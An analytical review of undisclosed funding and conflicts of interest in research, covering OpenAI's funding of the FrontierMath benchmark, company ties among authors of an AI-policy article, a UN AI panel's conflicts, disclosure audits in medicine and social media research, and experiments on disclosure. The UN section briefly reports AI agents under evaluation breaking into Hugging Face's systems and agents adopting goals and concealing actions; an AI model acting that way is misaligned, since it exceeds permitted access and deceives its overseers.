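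On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A few hours before the announcement, Epoch had posted the fifth version of its paper. The first four versions did not acknowledge OpenAI. The fifth thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention money or what OpenAI had received in return. One reader later asked whether "support" meant funding.

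OpenAI funded Epoch's math benchmark, FrontierMath, and had most of the problems and solutions. This became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. The contractor wrote that many of the mathematicians had not known who was funding their work, and that Epoch did not tell them even when it updated the FrontierMath paper. Most had apparently assumed that only Epoch would run the test.

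Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply on the forum, Fortune (2025) reported. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing its funder, or OpenAI's access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically, and it had not named the lab. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder.

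Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only in time for the o3 announcement.

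However, the contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It explains why the public did not hear about OpenAI in November, but not why many of the mathematicians were unaware that any AI company was involved. Epoch blamed poor communication. Some people on the forum suspected that Epoch had kept quiet because contributors might have refused to take part. Another commenter suggested that the staff who recruited the mathematicians may not have been in the meetings with OpenAI, which is at least as plausible in an organisation of about 20 people.

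Epoch also gave inconsistent descriptions of its main safeguard, a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu first wrote as if the set already existed and allowed Epoch to verify OpenAI's results. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set, and Epoch's statement confirmed that it was still finalising the 50 problems. Epoch therefore could not yet have used the full set to check o3's score. The lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

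OpenAI's access to the problems matters more than its money, because access could have raised the score directly. The company could have trained a model on the solutions. Besiroglu reported that OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but only verbally, and several people urged him to get the promise in writing. OpenAI could also have tested many versions of a model on the problems and kept the changes that helped. That would have raised the score faster than the model's general ability in mathematics, and rival companies would not have had the same opportunity.

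Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. The contractor, who had passed on a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, conceded that the rumour was wrong if the denial was true. OpenAI also had little time to exploit the problems, since Epoch seems to have started creating them only around September. None of the critics produced evidence that access had inflated o3's score. They complained that readers had no way to take that possibility into account.

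The mathematicians had a separate complaint. Conference disclosure rules are designed for readers, and a paper names its funder only after the contributors have done the work. Some contributed because they believed a hard, private test would warn the world about dangerous models, and they might have refused to help an AI company improve its own. Others might have asked for more money. The contractor pointed out that people often accept less from a non-profit than they would from a project commissioned by OpenAI. One estimate on the forum, based on Epoch's job advertisements, put the pay at $300 to $1,000 per problem.

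In its statement, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It also contacted existing contributors individually. It disclosed that investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot version and that OpenAI had commissioned a further set of even harder problems.

Epoch had released the paper as a preprint, so it had no duty to name its funder. NeurIPS would have required the authors to name OpenAI in the final version, but they would not have had to disclose that the company owned the problems and had the solutions. FAccT's 2023 questions about a funder's role would have revealed more. Epoch has acknowledged that OpenAI provided technical expertise for developing the benchmark, which surely counts as a role in designing the study. But even FAccT did not ask whether a funder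 had seen the answers to the test, which is probably the most useful question to ask about a benchmark.

A compulsory rule might also have helped Epoch in its negotiations. Authors who have promised to keep a funder's name secret cannot honestly complete a funding statement, so they must get permission or publish elsewhere. If Epoch had planned to submit the paper to a conference with such a rule, it could have told OpenAI that it could not keep the funding secret. But OpenAI could still have insisted on secrecy until the final version was due.

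### The article on evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to measures against it. They also called for testing, incident reporting, and more research on how much AI adds to existing dangers. Politicians were making similar arguments. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill that year, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

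*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the article's seventeen authors had jobs or roles at companies that the article did not mention. The article did list the authors' universities. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others were co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI regulation might affect.

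The first version contained no note about other affiliations. In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" in addition to their universities and that everyone was expressing personal views. Casper and colleagues regard this as inadequate because it still doesn't name the companies. The disclaimer is also unfair to the other twelve authors, because readers learn that some of the seventeen have outside ties but not which authors do, and so may suspect all of them.

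The ties could have influenced the article to favor having lawmakers wait for stronger evidence, since delay benefits companies facing regulation. Casper and colleagues compare the article's argument to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' past calls for more research. But many people without company ties also favor waiting, and the critics reported no industry affiliation for twelve of the article's authors. Casper and colleagues also describe the supporters of evidence-based AI policy as diverse and warn against judging them from isolated quotations.

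Casper and colleagues go further than their evidence when they describe the ties as "conveniently hidden". A vice president of Meta and the founders of well-known companies are public figures, and anyone could find their jobs by searching their names. The article's authors may have been following the academic habit of listing one main affiliation. Casper and colleagues were also arguing against the article's conclusions, so they had a reason to make the omission look bad. Their list of affiliations is easy to check, though, and a busy legislator is unlikely to look up seventeen people.

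Policymakers who read the article had to rely to some extent on the authors' judgement, because nobody can calculate how much evidence a government should require before it acts. The university affiliations made that judgement look more detached than it may have been. The ties may still matter less than they would in an experiment, because the article is an argument and readers can partly decide for themselves whether it is sound.

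Most disclosure rules for published research would have revealed these ties. At NeurIPS, for example, a professor who had founded a company would have had to declare the income from it. But the article appeared online, outside the venues that enforce such rules. Casper and colleagues appeal to ethical standards for disclosure in research, but nobody had the authority to enforce them here. The authors' universities may well have known about the companies, but that would not have helped the article's readers.

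### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on the technology's opportunities and risks. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Governments use the panel's reports in their discussions of AI policy, but the panel can't regulate anyone.

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief on a specific topic. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded in the brief that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Because the panel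 was assessing an incident at a particular company, its members' ties to AI companies mattered more than they would have in a general survey of research.

Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The investigation also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

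Some of the panel's direct ties to AI companies were already public. When the UN announced its candidates, CTV News reported that they included Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. According to the UN's *Panel Members* page, some members come from the private sector. Ties through donors are harder to see, because a person's affiliation doesn't show who funds their work.

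Ahmed infers from the ties that the panel is only "supposedly" independent. The strength of that inference depends on what the donors did. An investor in an AI company gains if the company does well, while someone who gave money to OpenAI when it was a small non-profit may have no financial stake in it today. A panel member whose research depends on either donor might still hesitate to offend them, but the investor has a much clearer reason to care what the panel concludes about the company.

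The direction in which such ties would push the panel is also hard to predict. A member who wanted to protect OpenAI would hardly have welcomed the brief on Hugging Face, but a donor who had funded both an AI company and research into AI's dangers might be pleased by an alarming report. The brief's conclusions therefore do not show whether the ties had any effect.

The UN acknowledged that members had conflicts, but it could still defend everything they wrote. A panel that recruits leading AI experts will almost inevitably include some with conflicts, so it needs a good procedure for handling those conflicts.

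The existing procedure comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members must keep their disclosures up to date.

A June 2025 draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The final resolution makes disclosure compulsory but omits those words. A member with a grant from a foundation that had also backed OpenAI would probably have counted this as a perceived conflict under the draft. Under the final text, the member could decide that the grant did not affect their impartiality and not disclose it. The NIH regulation has not left a similar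 decision to researchers since 2011.

The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it does not specify who reviews them or when a member must stay out of a discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes this vagueness to governments' failure to agree on detailed principles for the panel. The resolution they adopted did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

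The UN General Assembly required more openness about money for the panel itself. It invited companies, foundations and governments to contribute, on the condition that their contributions were public. However, the resolution provides no way to learn whether a foundation that contributes also funds one of the panel's members.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden had pointed out these problems eleven weeks before the Byline Times report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. The UN says in its *FAQ* that the disclosure requirement helps keep the panel's advice impartial,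 and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

Tucker and colleagues compared the AI panel with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up its own committee, with rules on when members must step aside. They also recommend pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

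Their own article is a good example of the openness they want, disclosing that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel and naming the funders of the authors' laboratory. Its publisher, the website Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, which shares a name with one of the panel's donors.

Published declarations would still reveal only part of a tie that runs through a donor. The medical journals' form would show that a foundation had given a member a grant, but not that the foundation had also financed an AI company. Berk Ustun addressed a similar problem at FAccT by naming Amazon as well as the NSF. The UN could likewise ask panel members to disclose what they know about where a funder's money comes from or what else it has financed.

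If Professor A joined the panel, the consulting fees and the shares in Company X would clearly belong in the disclosure to the UN. The $100,000 gift to the research group probably would too, as a professional interest. If X first hired Professor A a month after the appointment, they would have to update the disclosure. But readers of a panel brief about X would not learn about any of these ties unless the UN or Professor A published them.

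## Audits that checked disclosure statements against other records

In each of the three AI disputes, the ties came out because somebody looked into that particular case. Auditors look for undisclosed ties in many papers at once by comparing what authors declared with a record that somebody else keeps. In medicine, they can use Open Payments, the federal register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. Nobody keeps a similar register for computer scientists, so auditors have to piece one together from CVs, old papers and company announcements.

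### Medical papers and Open Payments

*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, a 2024 review, covered 56 studies of pelvic mesh, an implant that surgeons use to support weakened pelvic organs. The auditors added up what companies had paid each of the 247 authors who were American doctors over three years. They found that 149 had received more than $100. Only 28 of these had declared a conflict of interest, while 101 had stated that they had none and 20 had made no statement.

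Fifty-four of the authors who disclosed nothing had received between $100 and $1,000, which may have covered a few meals and a taxi. The NIH regulation would not require disclosure of most payments that small, but NeurIPS sets no minimum.

A newer audit, *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (January 2026), left out small payments. It covered talks at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of an American surgical society that requires speakers to disclose company ties. Of the 683 authors the auditors could match with the register, 82 had disclosed nothing despite receiving payments that the auditors classed as significant. The auditors put this at 12 per cent of authors and concluded that the other 88 per cent had disclosed appropriately.

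That conclusion is too generous, because most of the 88 per cent had no significant payments to disclose. Only 165 authors had any, and half of them disclosed nothing. Of the 83 who disclosed something, 37 left out a company that had paid them. The failure rate can therefore be 12 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on whether the auditor divides by all authors or only by those with something to declare.

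Some audits have found much better compliance. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* examined 21 papers on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease and counted only payments relevant to the research. Of the 116 authors with such payments, 77 per cent had disclosed all of them and 13 per cent had disclosed none. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* found that only one author of the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines had failed to report a tie from the year before publication. But more than half of the authors had had company ties in the previous three years, and the short look-back period meant that older ties did not have to be declared.

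Authors look more honest when auditors count only recent, relevant payments, but small or irrelevant payments can't explain all the omissions. *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors* (Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues, 2022) covered 118 doctors who had published in two leading American journals. The 23 best-paid had received $6.32 million in total and had not disclosed $3 million of it.

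### José Baselga

In September 2018 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The New York Times used Open Payments to check the disclosures in papers by José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Nine companies had paid Baselga nearly $3.5 million since August 2013. More than $3 million of this came from the drug company Roche, mostly for his stake in a start-up that Roche had bought. He had published nearly 180 papers since 2013 and had reported no company ties in 60 per cent of them, according to ProPublica. One of these papers described a Roche-sponsored trial of a Roche drug. In it, Baselga reported that he had "nothing to disclose", while 14 co-authors reported ties to Roche.

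Baselga said the omissions were unintentional and promised to correct 17 papers, but argued that 62 others did not need a disclosure because they described conceptual, laboratory or other early-stage work. This defence is weak because companies use early research to decide which drugs to develop. In about two-thirds of the papers where he had left out company ties, at least one co-author had listed some. The Cancer Letter's *José Baselga resigns as physician-in-chief at Memorial Sloan Kettering* (2018) reported the hospital's complaint that disclosure rules were vague and inconsistent, which was a fair point. An AI researcher could similarly argue that a company was not "broadly relevant" to a theoretical paper at NeurIPS.

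Baselga resigned from the hospital within a week. *Top Cancer Doctor Resigns as Editor of Medical Journal* (Thomas and Ornstein, 2018) reports that he also resigned under pressure in December as editor of a cancer journal. The hospital said it had known about the outside work all along. The journals could have found most of the payments in a free public database, but the editor of one leading journal told ProPublica that journals lacked the resources to check routinely. The association that published Baselga's journal threatened a three-year ban for authors who hid ties, but had never imposed one.

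### Social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit in a field without a register. Social media researchers often depend on the platforms for data, and the platforms have an interest in what the researchers find about possible harms.

The auditors searched for research articles on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals, and found 295 papers by 1,210 authors. They identified the years in which each author had worked for, received funding from, or written a paper with staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft or the company formerly called Twitter, all of which own social media platforms. Most of the information came from OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications, and from the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. The auditors then confirmed every job and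 grant by hand from a separate source.

They counted a paper as having a "disclosable" tie if at least one author had a tie within the journal's look-back period, which they took to be three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science. They also read each paper to see what it disclosed.

Readers could identify a company tie in 20 per cent of the 295 papers (about 60), from the affiliations, the competing-interests statement, the acknowledgements or elsewhere. The auditors found one in 49 per cent (about 145), with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

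In 227 of the papers, the authors explicitly declared no competing interests, but 42 per cent of these papers, or about 95, had a tie. Not all of those authors were hiding their ties, since authors can report a tie in one part of a paper and deny it in another. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper led by Bak-Coleman, describes several cases in which authors named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests. It suggests that researchers often think their company ties are irrelevant to their choices.

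Authors with ten years of company funding and collaboration disclosed these ties in about 58 per cent of their papers. That was only six percentage points more than authors with one year, and the difference could be due to chance. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time either.

The ties were concentrated among a small group of researchers who published often in the leading journals. Only 21 per cent of the authors had a tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie, and almost everyone with six or more did. The auditors could not tell whether companies seek out prominent researchers or working with a company makes researchers prominent.

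Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention, measured by citations, news coverage, social media posts and references in policy documents. Privileged access to data might explain this just as well as company publicity.

Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may prefer studies that blame users rather than products, or they may simply have funded people who already worked on misinformation. The study did not examine whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies.

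### Editors and reviewers

Editors and reviewers can also favour a company by helping some papers and blocking others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. They found that 34 per cent of these editors had recent company ties, and that the editors with ties had handled about a third of the papers. None of the published papers mentioned an editor's tie.

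The auditors describe the editors as nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie, but they had a better chance of finding an editor's tie because they read the editors' CVs where these were available and did not do this for all 1,210 authors. It is unclear whether the editors broke any rule. Under its *Competing Interests* policy, Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, requires editors to declare their interests and may exclude them from handling a paper. The publisher does not say in the policy that readers will see these declarations, so some editors may have told the journal privately.

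The figure of 34 per cent is not especially high by medical standards. *Industry payments to physician journal editors* (Wong, Avalos and Callaham, 2019) found company payments to 212 of 333 senior editors (64 per cent) at 35 medical journals.

Editors with company ties handled about six papers by people they had recently written with, or 11 per cent of the papers they handled, while the other editors handled none. The Springer Nature policy gives a shared publication as an example of a reason for an editor to step aside. However, six papers are weak evidence that company ties and favouritism are linked.

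Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 49 papers named theirs. Of the 82 named reviewers, 30 per cent had a recent company tie. The auditors assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate and that every paper had at least two reviewers. On that basis, they estimated that 80 per cent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

This figure is much less reliable than the 49 per cent. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't, and the estimate treats a reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Google employee the same as an author whose laboratory depends on funding from Meta. It measures how many papers involved someone with a tie to a company, and does not show that companies influenced four papers in five.

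### What the headline figure depends on

The most debatable choice in the study was counting past co-authorship with company staff. Collaboration was the most common type of tie, ahead of funding, and employment was relatively rare. Many academics would not think to declare a paper written with someone at Microsoft three years earlier, and the rules don't clearly tell them to. Springer Nature's policy asks authors about funding, employment, shares and fees, but does not list co-authorship. It also asks about "professional interests" and "personal relationships", and says its list is incomplete, so an author could read it either way. The policies PNAS published in 2020 asked authors to disclose "any association" that others could reasonably perceive as a financial or personal competing interest. They also barred members of the National Academy of Sciences who submitted their own papers from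 choosing reviewers who had worked with the authors in the past 48 months. Under NeurIPS's disclosure rules, an unpaid collaboration would not count.

There is a reasonable case for counting past collaboration as a conflict of interest. A researcher who needs a platform's data for the next project has a motive not to annoy the platform, even without payment, and publishers already accept that co-authorship can bias an editor. But calling an old collaboration "undisclosed" sounds like an accusation, and an author who left one out has not clearly broken a rule.

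The 49 per cent would fall if co-authorship did not count as a tie. The paper's main text does not report by how much, and the auditors have not released their data because readers could identify the individuals in it. If a third of the papers with ties had only co-authorship ties, for example, the figure would drop to about 33 per cent.

Removing the papers whose only tie was a collaboration might change the rate of non-disclosure less. The auditors found a similar mix of funding, employment and collaboration in the papers that disclosed a tie and the papers that did not. If collaboration-only papers made up a similar share of each group, removing them would shrink both groups in proportion, and most of the remaining papers with ties would still not disclose those ties.

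The study also counts a tie to any of the four companies, whatever the money was for and whichever platform the paper examined. The auditors argue that research on one platform can affect its competitors and findings about social media in general can affect them all. This reasoning makes sense for a Meta grant and a paper about Twitter, but is less convincing for a Microsoft grant in an unrelated area of computer science, since Microsoft's main interest in social media is LinkedIn. A stricter test of relevance, like the one in the bowel-disease audit, would lower the figure again.

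Covering only four companies has the opposite effect, because the study misses ties to other companies, such as a grant from the owner of TikTok or Snapchat. The effect is probably modest, because a third of the authors with ties had them to more than one of the four companies. Many researchers funded by a fifth company would therefore already be counted.

The auditors' check suggests that funding missing from the public data is a much bigger problem. They compared the editors' CVs with the public data they had used for authors. Only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data. The editors are a small group, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 25 per cent, which is still low. Most of the missing years involved Meta or Google. Companies do not announce every grant, and researchers do not always acknowledge their grants in papers.

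Dividing 49 by 0.14 would not show that nearly everyone has a tie, because the check covers years of funding, and one detected tie within the look-back period is enough to count a paper. Because the funding is so concentrated, many of the missing years probably belong to people whose other ties the auditors had found. Still, some papers they classed as independent must have had company funding. CVs only partly solve the problem, because they rarely list shares or consulting fees.

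The auditors call their 49 per cent a conservative lower bound, which is correct under their definition of a tie. If only financial ties count, the figure could be too high, because it includes collaborations, or too low, because the search missed most of the funding. Nobody can tell which without the underlying data.

The audit also sampled only leading journals, which attract prominent researchers, who have more ties, so the share may be lower in ordinary social science journals. The figure is at best weak evidence about AI papers. Only 8 per cent of the social media papers had an author employed by a company, whereas Bosten and Kleinberg found authors from industry on more than a third of language-processing papers in 2024. AI papers may therefore have more company ties, but readers can see more of them in the affiliations.

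### What an audit of AI papers would need

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of AI papers, or of AI safety papers in particular. The existing studies each do part of what such an audit would require. Hagendorff and Meding relied on what authors had written in their papers, as did Gnewuch and colleagues, so both would miss any ties the authors left out.

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from large technology companies. They counted research grants, support during a doctorate, and jobs, including internships and consulting. Of the 148 professors with enough information to judge, 125 (84 per cent) had received such money at some point in their careers. Depending on the other 119, the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 47 to 91 per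 cent. Many of these ties would be too old for any disclosure rule, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not check what the professors had declared in their papers.

An audit could use the set of papers that *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) assembled. It contains 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The university papers would be more interesting to audit, since readers already know who employs the scientists at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But six elite universities are hardly typical, so an audit meant to describe the whole field would need to add others.

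Collecting the disclosure statements would also be fairly easy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) used a language model to extract statements about the use of AI tools from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 3,216 from EMNLP. An auditor could do the same for funding and competing interests. NeurIPS would be the best place to start, because its authors have had to disclose both since 2020. At a conference without such a rule, a missing statement would not show that anyone had broken one.

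Finding the ties is the hard part of an audit. An auditor could combine CVs, the employment histories that authors enter in their conference profiles, earlier acknowledgements and company lists of award winners. These sources would reveal many jobs and some grants, but the check on the social media editors suggests that they would miss most company funding unless the CVs were thorough. Open Payments covers the part of the field where doctors work with AI products, but it does not help with researchers who test chatbots. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) studied payments in the area that Open Payments covers.

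California's Form 700-U would allow a small but much better audit. An auditor could list the Berkeley professors who publish on AI safety at NeurIPS, ask the university for their forms, and compare them with the disclosure statements in the professors' papers. But the forms cover only ties to whoever funds the professor's research. Only the companies have full records of their own consultants, gifts and computing credits.

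Suppose Professor A had declared no competing interests, and an auditor searched for ties to Company X as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts among the ties that public data do not reveal. The auditor would find the free model access only if an earlier paper had thanked X for it, and the student's internship only if it had led to a publication or X had announced it as a fellowship. The auditor could easily record the safety test as independent of X. If Professor A worked at Berkeley, a request for the Form 700-U would at least reveal the gift.

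## Experiments on how people respond to a disclosure

Even if every author declared every tie, readers would still have to use the information well. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that disclosure works only if people estimate how far a conflict of interest has distorted the advice and correct for it by the right amount, and if the disclosure does no harm of its own. In several experiments people corrected too little, and in some the disclosure made the advice worse. But disclosure can also discourage people from taking on a conflict.

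### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They assigned each of 147 students to be an adviser or an estimator. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed its value, and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

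In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one of these two groups, a note in large type under each suggestion told the estimator about the adviser's incentive. Advisers also privately wrote down their own best guess, for a separate reward, so the researchers could see how much they exaggerated.

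The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results.

| | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
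| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators seem to have become a little warier, since the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by about $2.50. But the suggestions had risen by $4, so the extra caution did not make up for the worse advice. The increase in estimators' errors was statistically significant. The drop in their earnings was borderline significant, and the extra caution could have been due to chance.

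Under-discounting means correcting too little for a known bias. It happens partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In a smaller study that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. The suggestions shifted the students' answers up or down, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

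The coin jars had a weakness as a test: people tended to underestimate the value of the coins, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. Estimators who saw the disclosure guessed the right value on average, but their guesses varied more, so their typical error was larger.

To deal with this problem, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university from details such as floor area and the number of bedrooms. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,000 when it was secret and $255,000 when they disclosed it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, which tended to make their guesses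 more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure still affected people's earnings in much the same way as before.

### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. An adviser who wants a guess of $22 and expects the estimator to knock off $4 will suggest $26. In moral licensing, advisers feel less guilty about misleading people after warning them. Both would raise the suggestions, so the coin-jar results alone are not enough to tell them apart. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies that examined both mechanisms.

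*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) repeated the basic result with a different task. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. Advisers earned money if their partner guessed too high. Across 97 pairs, advisers overstated the number by an average of 29 dots when their incentive was secret and 92 when they had to disclose it. Their partners trusted the advice less after a disclosure but still made worse guesses. Loewenstein worked on both experiments, so this is not a fully independent replication.

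Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some of these experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results apply to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A doctor whose judgement has shifted without their noticing gives no such signal. For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

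### Pressure to follow the advice

People are sometimes more likely to follow advice after a disclosure, even though they trust it less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public to choose between two dice, each offering a set of prizes. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred the prizes for die A. In the main experiment, some advisers could win a prize only if the person they advised chose die B, and most of these advisers recommended it.

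When these advisers kept their incentive secret, 42 per cent of their partners chose the worse die, compared with 76 per cent when the advisers disclosed it. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 30 and 75 per cent. The partners could see both lists of prizes, so the disclosure did not make them think the worse die was better. They felt that refusing would deprive the adviser of a prize. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the discomfort of walking past someone begging.

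The first dice experiment also offers some evidence of moral licensing. Advisers whose partners had followed their advice to choose B could then pick either die for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their incentive, 62 per cent took the better die, which they had advised against, compared with 33 per cent of those who had kept it secret. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

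People may also worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of dishonesty. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) tested this on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. Passengers completed a short survey and could take $5 in cash or enter a lottery worth slightly less on average. With no advice, 8 per cent chose the lottery. This rose to 20 per cent when the interviewer recommended it, and to 42 per cent when he added that he would get a small bonus if they chose it.

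In three experiments that asked people to imagine a doctor's recommendation, participants were no more likely to say they would follow the advice after a disclosure, and in two of the experiments they were less likely. They also trusted the doctor less and worried more about causing offence. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how awkward a refusal would feel in person. Another possibility is that people resist bad medical advice more than bad advice about a lottery.

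The pressure drops when the disclosure comes from someone else. In another dice experiment, 75 per cent of people chose the worse die when the adviser disclosed the incentive personally, compared with 53 per cent when they read about it in their instructions. The pressure also drops when people can decide in private or change their minds later.

### Doctors who learn who funded a trial

Readers can also discount a research paper too much because of a disclosure. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked doctors to judge short summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers varied the strength of the trials' methods and, separately, the funding information in the summaries. The study was published in the New England Journal of Medicine, whose blog post *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012)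 reports that 269 internal medicine specialists took part and that each read about three trials.

The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones. But if a drug company had funded a trial, they considered it less rigorous, had less confidence in the result, and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

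Company funding lowered the doctors' opinion of a trial regardless of its quality. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, this concerned the researchers because they thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. A large, well-designed trial leaves a company less room to distort the result than a small, sloppy one. A doctor who trusts both less because of their funding may ignore a drug that works, and a company that pays for careful research gets less credit for it.

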